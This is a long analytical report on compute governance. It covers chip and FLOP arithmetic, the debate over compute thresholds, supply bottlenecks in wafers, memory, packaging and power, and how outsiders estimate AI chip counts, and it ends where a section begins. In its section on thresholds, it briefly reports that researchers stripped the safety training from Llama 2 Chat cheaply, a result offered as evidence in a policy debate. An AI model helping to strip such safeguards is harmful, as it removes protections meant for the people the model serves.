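# Hardware limits on cloud AI compute and what they mean for compute governance

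## How AI uses cloud chips, and why regulators look at them

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence through the chips and computing work it needs. People in the field use "compute" to mean both computing capacity (what a data centre's chips could do) and computing work (what a particular job used). Nearly all advanced AI runs on specialised chips in large data centres, and a few companies, mainly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, own most of those chips. The chips are so scarce that even very rich buyers have waited months or years for large orders.

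Governments have begun to use that scarcity. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which chips companies may sell to China, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. How much these measures can control AI depends a good deal on how AI uses the chips.

### Chips, clusters and clouds

The cloud chips used for AI are called accelerators, or AI chips. They do one kind of arithmetic, multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, with very many operations running at once. Neural networks, the type of program behind almost all current AI, consist mostly of that arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and analysts use its H100 as a standard for comparison. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

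A single accelerator has too little memory for a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 of them just to hold the model. Developers therefore use a cluster, a set of accelerators connected by fast network links so that they can work on one job. The links need to be fast because the chips constantly exchange results during training, and a slow link leaves expensive chips idle.

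Clusters are big physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the standard statement of the case for compute governance, gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. It draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

Most AI developers rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and rents out its machines over the internet. The developer chooses a type and number of chips and takes them either on demand, by the hour, or on a reservation that can last for years. It then sends its code and data to the provider's machines and runs the job remotely, while the provider powers and cools the machines and bills for the chip-hours. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, OpenAI and Anthropic don't own the vast majority of the chips they use.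 OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google's own AI lab presumably works mostly on Google's chips.

This arrangement gives the provider power that the developer lacks. Because the provider physically holds the chips, it decides who may send instructions to them and can even unplug them. A regulator who wants to learn about a training run, or stop one, can therefore go to the provider.

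### Measuring the work

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through a network and adjusting its parameters until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Both need accelerators, but a training run is one enormous job that occupies a single cluster for weeks or months. Inference consists of many small jobs that a company can spread over many places, each needing perhaps a few dozen chips at most.

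A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the work done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Training-compute thresholds use total FLOP, while US export law scores a chip largely by its speed. A slow cluster can do as much work as a fast one if it runs for longer, so a limit on speed doesn't by itself limit total work.

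Two formulas do most of the work in this field. The first estimates what a model needs:

**training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a chunk of text, usually a short word or part of one. The factor of six comes from counting operations per parameter for each token. The model does about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, to predict the next token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text thus needs about 10^26 FLOP. This rule of thumb leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

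The second formula gives what a cluster delivers:

**compute delivered (FLOP) = chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and machines break down.

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that number assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in suitably arranged data. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, about 989 trillion, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. If utilization is 40%, each chip does about 396 trillion operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 253 billion chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

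A developer can spend those chip-days in different ways:

- about 32,000 chips for 90 days
- one million chips for three days

The second option is more a calculation than a practical plan, because utilization tends to fall as a job spreads over more chips. But it shows that one can infer little about the hardware from a FLOP total. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the figure Sastry and colleagues use, the first cluster draws about 41 megawatts and the second about 1.3 gigawatts, again excluding cooling. The owner of a million H100s could finish the run in about three days, and could do about thirty such runs in the 90 days the smaller cluster needs for one.

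The result also depends on its assumptions. At 30% utilization, which Sastry and colleagues assume in an estimate of their own, the 90-day run needs about 43,000 chips. Forgetting to halve the advertised speed in the original calculation would give 16,000.

The same estimate puts the cost of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP training run, its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, at about $100 million, with H100s at roughly $5.60 an hour. The earlier example would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $390 million at that price. Few organisations can pay that much, which is a large part of why compute appeals to regulators.

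Inference skips the step that adjusts the parameters, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. The trillion-parameter model needs about two trillion FLOP for each token it reads or writes, a tiny fraction of the 10^26 FLOP used to train it. But after 50 trillion tokens, inference has used as much compute as training did, and a popular service can reach that total. Sastry and colleagues say that most AI compute already went to inference when they wrote, and cite an Amazon estimate of 90% and a Google figure of 60% of its machine-learning energy in 2019 to 2021. Both are company statements from before the chatbot boom, so they are better evidence that inference used most AI compute than of its exact share.

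### A common unit, and what it hides

Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts need a common unit to add them up. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of one H100 and calls the result H100-equivalents (H100e). Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Counting chips in H100 equivalents (H100e) by their 8-bit speed is convenient, but it ignores memory and networking. For example, the NVL version of the H100 counts as 0.84 H100e because, on NVIDIA's specification sheet, it has 84% of the 8-bit speed of the standard SXM version.

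| | H100 SXM | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed, with sparsity (trillion operations/s) | 3,958 | 3,341 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 94 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.9 |
| Link to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 600 |

The H100e count doesn't reflect the NVL's larger, faster memory or its links to other chips, which are a third slower. Because of these differences, the NVL may well be better for some inference jobs and worse for a big training run.

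*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a worldwide pause mechanism, explains the importance of memory using arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a job performs per byte moved in or out of memory. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a job has to do about 295 operations per byte to keep the chip from sitting idle while data loads. A model that writes text for a single user does only about one, because it reads two bytes for each parameter and does two operations with it. Providers get around this by serving many users in one batch. Even so, a fleet's H100e measures only the most arithmetic it can do, and how close a job gets to that maximum depends on parts of the hardware that the unit leaves out.

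### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues base their argument partly on the importance of compute to AI progress. In the data they use, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Developers paid for that growth because it improved their systems. Researchers have found fairly smooth "scaling laws" in which a model's error on its training task falls as compute rises, although particular skills can still appear suddenly.

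Regulators also look at compute because it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues attribute this to four properties of compute.

**Detectability.** A frontier cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips, tens of megawatts of power, a building that can cover several football fields, permits and a large grid connection. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of an ordinary data centre doesn't show whether its machines train AI or run payroll software.

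Chips are **excludable**, which means their owner can refuse to let someone use them. A chip that one customer is using is also unavailable to others at that moment. Many people can use a published algorithm at once, and nobody can refuse them access. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

**Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and read their speed, memory and bandwidth from the specification sheet. Talent is much harder to quantify. Measuring how much compute went into a given model is also harder than counting chips, and Sastry and colleagues concede that the methods for doing so are not fully standardized.

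A few firms dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips, so a government that can influence those firms can influence most of the world's supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on to print the finest patterns on silicon. When the paper came out, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs.

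The last property, concentration, could change because it depends on the current state of the chip industry. A 40-megawatt building will remain detectable, but a rival chip industry may emerge, and export controls give China more reason to build one. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the time left to make use of this concentration is getting shorter, while the more ambitious technical controls still need years of development.

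Regulators normally restrict harmful uses of a product rather than its ingredients, which could be an objection to regulating chips. Sastry and colleagues also expect rules on the use of AI, but doubt that these would be enough for the worst risks. Once a model exists, someone can steal it or its developer can publish it, and a copy can then run on a modest number of unmonitored chips. A pathogen designed with AI would also do its damage far from the computer that produced the design. For such risks, the last good opportunity to intervene may come before or during training, when the project is still large and in one place.

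Sastry and colleagues derive three tools from the four properties. Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI, for instance through reports from cloud providers or an international register of chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute, for example through subsidies for university researchers or a joint international project. Enforcement means using compute to make people follow rules. A provider could cut off a customer who breaks them, or chips could be designed so that they can't join clusters above a certain size. Reporting is closer to ready, since it can draw on records that providers already keep for billing, whereas the paper calls enforcement by technical means "highly speculative". Sastry and colleagues also warn that each tool can reduce privacy, leak commercial secrets or concentrate power, and they disagree among themselves about which tools are desirable.

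### Does compute track risk?

The main worry about this approach is that chips are a poor proxy for risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether a model's risks really change at any particular amount of compute, and doubts the relationship is stable enough to build rules on. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, at least a hundred times less than GPT-4. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given ability each year, although the most capable models of the day have kept needing more.

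Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" and advises against using it to decide whether to allow a risky activity. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) agrees that a model's measured capabilities are a better guide, but notes that they are harder to measure and mostly unavailable before the model exists, whereas a developer can calculate training FLOP in advance. It therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that requiring developers only to register a large model does little harm if the model turns out to be safe.

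That seems right about false alarms, but it doesn't address misses, the dangerous models that stay under the threshold. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker then led, suggests thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Changing the threshold helps when algorithms improve, but small specialised models like AlphaFold need a different kind of rule.

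Inference makes it more likely that a training threshold will miss a capable model. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this could make a model below a training threshold as capable as those above it, but the gains can level off, and someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that current rules govern training while capability depends increasingly on how people run models, and that training thresholds are useful for screening but not sufficient.

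Still, heavy inference also needs chips, so the objection weakens the case for rules on training runs more than the case for monitoring large concentrations of hardware. It weakens both once a capable model is small enough to run on a home computer.

How much of the case for compute governance holds up is mostly a question of fact, and the evidence is spread across several kinds of sources. Company accounts and industry records can show what limits the supply of chips and power, though firms choose what to disclose. Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips are based largely on sales, so they are better at showing who bought the chips than how the chips are used. Cloud prices and contracts show who gets capacity when it runs short. Several years of export controls are the closest thing to a trial of denying chips to a country, but nobody can observe what would have happened in China without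 them. Laws on training runs and cloud customers specify what companies must report, but don't show whether they comply. Engineering studies help show whether a large training run has to happen at one conspicuous site. The evidence on controlling inference, and on checking remotely where a chip is and what it's doing, comes from feasibility studies and technical tests. A method that works with a cooperative cloud provider may fail against a government that wants to cheat.

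## Industry records: what limits the supply of chips and power

An accelerator passes through several companies before it can run in the cloud. TSMC prints the processor on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds dozens of large chips. A memory maker builds the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that go beside it. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory and mounts them on a substrate, a small, very dense circuit board. A server maker puts the result into a rack, and the data-centre owner needs a building with enough power and cooling to run it.

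A shortage at any one step holds up the whole product. The number of accelerators that can start work in a year is roughly the smallest of these:

- processor chips made ÷ processor chips per accelerator
- HBM stacks made ÷ stacks per accelerator
- packages finished
- places in data centres with power and cooling

The part of the supply chain with the least capacity limits the number of working accelerators, so expanding any other part doesn't increase that number. Companies disclose some capacity figures on calls with investors, and market researchers estimate the rest, often from conversations with suppliers.

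### Leading-edge wafers

Chip factories, or fabs, name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, though the number is now more a brand than a measurement. TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, matters most here. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, nearly every major accelerator family moved to N3 in 2026, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. The article cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, that AI accounts for just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. SemiAnalysis also expected TSMC to run N3 above 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, which TSMC can do by moving some manufacturing steps to other fabs.

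TSMC's published figures make a large AI share of its 3-nanometre (N3) chips plausible, but they can't confirm 60%. According to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC reported on its October 2026 investor call that N3 chips brought in 33% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI accelerators but also other processors, made up 68% of total revenue, and smartphones 21%.

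TSMC could make some additional AI chips from N3 wafers now meant for smartphones. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of these wafers would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUv7s. Those TPUs would equal almost 3.5 million H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rate, and TSMC could make them without building a new fab. High memory prices have already freed some wafers by weakening phone sales. But if AI does take 86% of N3 in 2027, few phone wafers will be left to move.

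After that, more chips require more fabs. TSMC gave these dates in October 2026 for its new 3-nanometre plants:

| Plant | Position in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | Plan on schedule | 2028 |

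A finished building in Arizona still needs most of a year before it produces chips in volume. The additional Tainan fab will take 15 to 20 months from its announcement, even though TSMC already has staff, suppliers and other fabs nearby. In the meantime, the company is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work. It also expects annual capacity on its newer 2-nanometre process to more than double in 2027.

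TSMC can't expand capacity much faster by spending more, because it depends on ASML and other equipment makers. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, acknowledged on a call in October that chipmaking equipment was in tight supply. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that the company raised its sales forecast on that call but kept its 2026 investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion.

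Part of the shortage comes from investment decisions TSMC made years ago. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. The company had reasons to be careful. Maruccia writes in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that the rush of IT spending during the pandemic left it with idle lines and thinner margins, and the same could happen if AI customers ran out of money.

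Maruccia also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that TSMC turned down requests for extra production from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which has TPUs made for Google. According to Maruccia, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. That ratio probably overstates the shortage, because customers who expect rationing have good reason to ask for more than they need.

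### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. Only SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in volume for the leading accelerators. They make it on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM (S&P Global, 2026), so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones, laptops and regular servers.

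SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the generation now entering use. The market researcher TrendForce published figures in June 2026 that allow a rough check of this estimate, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲*. The last row of the table below shows HBM's wafers per bit divided by the wafers per bit of all other DRAM.

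| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | about 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | about 13% |
| HBM's wafers per bit, relative to other DRAM | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The result is close to three. It is probably a little high, because TrendForce measured the wafer shares at the end of each year, when HBM's share was largest.

Memory is so tight that TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. It gave this forecast in Seoul on 18 November 2026, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, after forecasting a 121% rise in September. For HBM4 alone, it forecast $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, up from at least $2.05. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行*, which passes on a Korean report of the same event, gives the same HBM4 range.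 At the average prices, the memory in an accelerator with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM would go from about $3,800 to $8,500.

HBM prices are partly catching up with those of ordinary DRAM. Memory makers negotiate HBM prices once a year, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains, while ordinary DRAM prices rose every quarter from the second half of 2025. By early 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. Suppliers can therefore demand more from accelerator companies by threatening to use the wafers for other memory. The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* cites Korean press reports that Samsung asked for $4 to $5 per gigabit for HBM4, but notes that these are asking prices and the final contracts are not public.

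Accelerator companies have responded by planning to use less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) describes Nvidia considering several cheaper options for Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator, including stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve. The same number of memory chips would then fill one and a half times as many stacks. Each stack would use a third fewer memory chips, but its cost would fall by less because it would still need a base chip. TrendForce expects eight-layer stacks to cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. The change would reduce the memory that inference depends on heavily without changing the processor's H100e rating.

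New memory fabs are further off than new TSMC fabs. Omdia, another research firm, expects supply to improve only when the memory fabs open in 2028 and 2029, and HBM prices to start falling in 2030 (황, 2026, *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수*). Buyers also seem to expect a long shortage. Micron has sold all its HBM production through 2026 (eWeek, 2026, *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*). Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts.

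Some of the forecasts are much less reliable than their precise numbers suggest. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 68% now looks too high, because by late November TrendForce had lowered its forecast for 2027 memory sales, as 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂* reports. The lowered forecast was still about $1.57 trillion. Six days later DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, forecast $1.29 trillion for the same year.

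### Packaging and substrates

TSMC's CoWoS process places the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring and mounts the assembly on a substrate. Without that step, the processor can't exchange data with its memory fast enough. TSMC dominates this work too. Its managers said in July 2026 that packaging capacity was still short, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, which includes an automated Chinese summary of the call. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported the same month that Nvidia and others still faced shortages and that work was spilling over to other packaging and testing firms. Huang's promise in October of enough CoWoS capacity to meet customers' demand is a statement of intent and is weak evidence about the current queue.

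Packaging is growing faster than the other factory steps. In November, TrendForce forecast that CoWoS-type capacity would rise 83%, from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2027. DIGITIMES expects TSMC alone to reach 220,000 a month by then, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*. Other packaging firms may account for the difference.

The number of accelerators grows more slowly than the number of packaging wafers because the packages are getting bigger. TSMC now ships packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (up to about 858 square millimetres), and it is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. By area alone, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current largest size, but only nine of the next. Each bigger package can do more computation, but anyone estimating accelerator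 numbers from packaging capacity still has to know which size customers are ordering.

TSMC's hold on packaging looks weaker than its hold on wafers. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* reports that Wei conceded in October that competitors had attractive offers under some cost conditions. He maintained that CoWoS was still customers' first choice. TSMC doesn't mind some competition in packaging, since its managers said in July that rival packagers would help it sell more wafers.

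The substrate under the package has its own supply chain. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the film, called ABF, that forms the substrate's insulating layers. Specialists such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan turn the film into finished substrates. Citigroup analyst Laura Chen named ABF and the lasers that link servers over optical cable among the possible limits in a question on TSMC's October call. Her question is good evidence of what investors worry about, but not of how many accelerators are delayed by a lack of substrates.

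### Servers, power and cooling

A finished accelerator still needs a server, network links and a rack. Server makers assemble these in large numbers, and the work is much less concentrated than chipmaking. But a single missing part, such as an optical link, can delay installation by keeping a whole rack from joining its cluster. Cooling also causes delays, because the densest AI racks draw more than 100 kilowatts, too much for air cooling in an ordinary server hall. Their chips need piped liquid cooling, which many older data centres couldn't provide without a costly refit.

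A shortage of power is harder to fix. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, a site with one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run about 780,000 H100s, or fewer after accounting for cooling. Meta announced in 2025 that its Hyperion site in Louisiana could eventually grow to five gigawatts, although an announced size reflects a company's ambitions more than the power it has secured.

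The local utility and the grid operator decide when a very large data centre gets its connection. They have to study whether the grid can carry the load, and connecting the site then means building a substation and perhaps new power lines and power plants. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants finished in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from connection request to operation, and a very large data centre may have to wait for a new plant. Some developers avoid part of the wait by installing gas turbines on site, but they then have to wait for the turbines. Politics can also cause delays, as with the pause on data-centre approvals in Texas in August 2026.

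Chip suppliers are less worried about power. TSMC managers said in January 2026 that their large cloud customers had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier, according to the call summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October TSMC was sending teams to US data centres to check on construction and power. Wei said the reports were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared. He didn't publish the findings, and customers who want more wafers have an incentive to show TSMC's visitors their most advanced sites.

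### Which limit binds?

In January, TSMC's managers said that the main bottleneck for AI was the supply of TSMC wafers, not power. A few months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said the opposite on a podcast. He said Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

Microsoft and TSMC could well both have been right. Microsoft had ordered its chips long before and was short of places to put them, while TSMC was having to refuse orders. The industry has no single bottleneck at any moment, because buyers have secured different things in advance. Nvidia has its memory contracts, so it may be waiting for wafers, and a smaller chip designer may have secured neither memory nor wafers. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals*, reports that access to enough manufacturing capacity has become a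 key factor when companies choose a chip-design supplier.

Sean argues that memory will be tighter than packaging in 2027 because its capacity will grow more slowly. TrendForce expects Samsung and SK hynix's capacity for wiring HBM stacks together to rise from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. That is a 42% increase, about half the growth in packaging. Sean's guess is reasonable, but growth rates alone can't show which step will be tighter, because they leave out which was tighter to begin with. The comparison also depends on the height of the stacks. If every accelerator switched from twelve-layer stacks to eight-layer ones, the same memory wafers would fill 50% more stacks. The number of stacks could then grow by up to 113%, which is more than the growth in packaging.

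That extreme case won't happen, because some chips will still use the taller stacks and each wafer yields fewer of HBM4's larger memory chips. But it shows how quickly the bottleneck can move when engineers can design around it. In mid-2026, wafers, memory and packaging were all in short supply, so increasing the supply of one would soon have left production limited by another.

The main limits on supply are likely to shift as new plants open. TSMC's new 3-nanometre fabs are due to start operating in 2027 and 2028, and the extra memory fabs a little later. If both open on time and demand holds up, electricity could become the main limit towards the end of the decade, at least where new power plants and transmission lines take longest to build. The order of these limits could easily change if AI companies cut their spending.

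What limits supply depends on region as much as on date. Chinese cloud companies have cut their memory orders for 2027, and TrendForce attributes the cuts in data-centre storage drives to a shortage of GPUs. US export controls contribute to that shortage, and with fewer GPUs the companies need fewer of the parts that go around them. North American companies immediately took the DRAM that Chinese buyers gave up. In Taiwan, electricity matters for making chips, because TSMC's fabs need a great deal of it, and in January the company's managers called Taiwan's power supply their first concern.

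### Who gains from talk of shortage

Nearly everyone who describes the shortage has a commercial interest in how it is described. Scarcity helps TSMC keep prices high, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources thought TSMC was asserting this bargaining power increasingly openly on its October call. Yet TSMC can't stress the shortage too much, or customers will take their designs to Intel or Samsung. It also benefits from the view that electricity supply isn't a problem, because investors would otherwise wonder whether its customers can use all the chips they have ordered.

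Memory makers were negotiating their 2027 HBM contracts while the news was reporting forecasts that prices would double, which may have helped them. Nvidia can cite a shortage as proof of demand, and a cloud company that misses its growth target would rather blame a lack of chips or power than a lack of customers. Firms like TrendForce and SemiAnalysis don't sell chips, but they sell research on the chip market, and much of their information comes from companies with an interest in what the research finds.

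Companies' spending is better evidence of the demand they expect than their public statements are. TSMC loses money if it builds fabs that nobody needs, so its plan to invest much more in 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years suggests it believes in the demand. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments is similar evidence. Companies can still misjudge demand, though. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the rush to build memory capacity could end in a glut, and memory makers have been through gluts before.

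### What this means for control

Like ASML and TSMC, the three HBM makers are useful control points because production is concentrated among so few companies. A government could get them to keep records or refuse customers without visiting any data centres. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* said that every leading AI chip still goes through TSMC's factories. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market to rise from 67.8% in 2026 to 71.3% in 2027. Packaging may become a weaker control point as Intel and others take on more of it. Power is a still weaker control point for a global regime because thousands of utilities and local authorities make the decisions, though each can learn a lot about the sites it connects.

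TSMC already visits data centres, for purely commercial reasons, to find out whether its customers' customers have somewhere to put the chips. Regulators could ask for much of the same information. It would cover planned sites and their power supply, but wouldn't reveal what the finished clusters compute.

Long lead times also give regulators some warning. A new fab is public knowledge more than a year before it produces anything, and a large grid connection usually takes even longer. But control over manufacturing takes time to have an effect, and it can slow the growth of a customer's computing capacity without removing what the customer already has. If a government cut off a customer at TSMC today, chips already in packaging plants and warehouses could still reach that customer for months, and the accelerators in its data centres would keep running for years.

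Any fixed number written into a rule will quickly become outdated. TrendForce expects AI chip shipments to grow by 54% in 2027, so a register complete at the end of 2026 would miss a very large share of the world's accelerators a year later unless somebody kept adding to it. A limit set as a number of chips would also become outdated, and under it a Rubin Ultra with eight-layer memory would count the same as one with twelve-layer memory.

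## Chip counts: how much AI compute exists, who owns it and who uses it

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate the number from company accounts, analysts' reports and pictures of data centres. Epoch AI's published estimates are probably the most complete. Its datasets cover the largest designers' chip sales, who owns those chips, how much capacity five leading developers use, and the size of individual data centres. SemiAnalysis has a competing model of data centres but sells it to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

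The public datasets are partly built from one another. The owners dataset starts from the sales figures, and the data-centre dataset's guesses about which chips are in a building are based on the owners dataset. Agreement between two of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, AMD and Google, the calculation starts with money:

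**chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ its average price**

Nvidia publishes its revenue from computing hardware every quarter, but rarely says how many chips of each model it sold or what customers paid. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) divides the revenue among models using remarks on investor calls, and takes prices from analysts and the press. It estimates that the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) had brought in about $126 billion by October 2025. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

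Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion. The lower count is fairly close to his, but the estimated revenue is a quarter higher than his figure. Some of the gap may come from Huang's rounding, and some may come from server parts and cheaper cards that Nvidia reports under the same heading. Even so, the Nvidia estimates are the most reliable in the dataset because they can be checked against a company figure.

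Google's TPUs are harder to count because neither Google nor Broadcom, through which Google buys them, publishes a price. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and perhaps 90% of the custom accelerator revenue came from Google, so Google spent around $12 billion. To estimate the price per chip, You et al. add up the cost of the processor, memory and packaging, then add Broadcom's profit. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make, it sells for $12,500 at a 60% gross margin and $10,000 at 50%. Assuming a 50% margin instead of 60% therefore raises the estimated number of chips by a quarter.

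For Huawei, the dataset relies on outside analysts, who disagree widely. Their figures for 2025 run from 200,000 chips to about 800,000.

The worst known error is in the estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips rather than selling them, so there are no sales to count. Josh You and colleagues instead estimated that two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million Trainium2s. They guessed that this was about half of the total, which gave 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In March 2026 Epoch AI switched to figures that Amazon had disclosed, and the estimate fell to about 1.4 million.

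The estimate for the Indiana campus also fell, from an expected million chips by 9 January 2026 in the original documentation to about 700,000 at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The cut in the Trainium2 total removed about 700,000 H100e (at 0.66 H100e per chip), which was 44% of the Trainium2 estimate but less than 4% of the world total.

Most of the sales estimates come with a 90% interval. The modellers give each uncertain input, such as a price or a profit margin, a range of likely values. They then repeat the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and the interval is the middle 90% of the results. It typically runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. But the method only covers errors the modellers thought to include, and the true number of Trainium2s was well outside their estimated range.

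### Twenty million sold, fewer running

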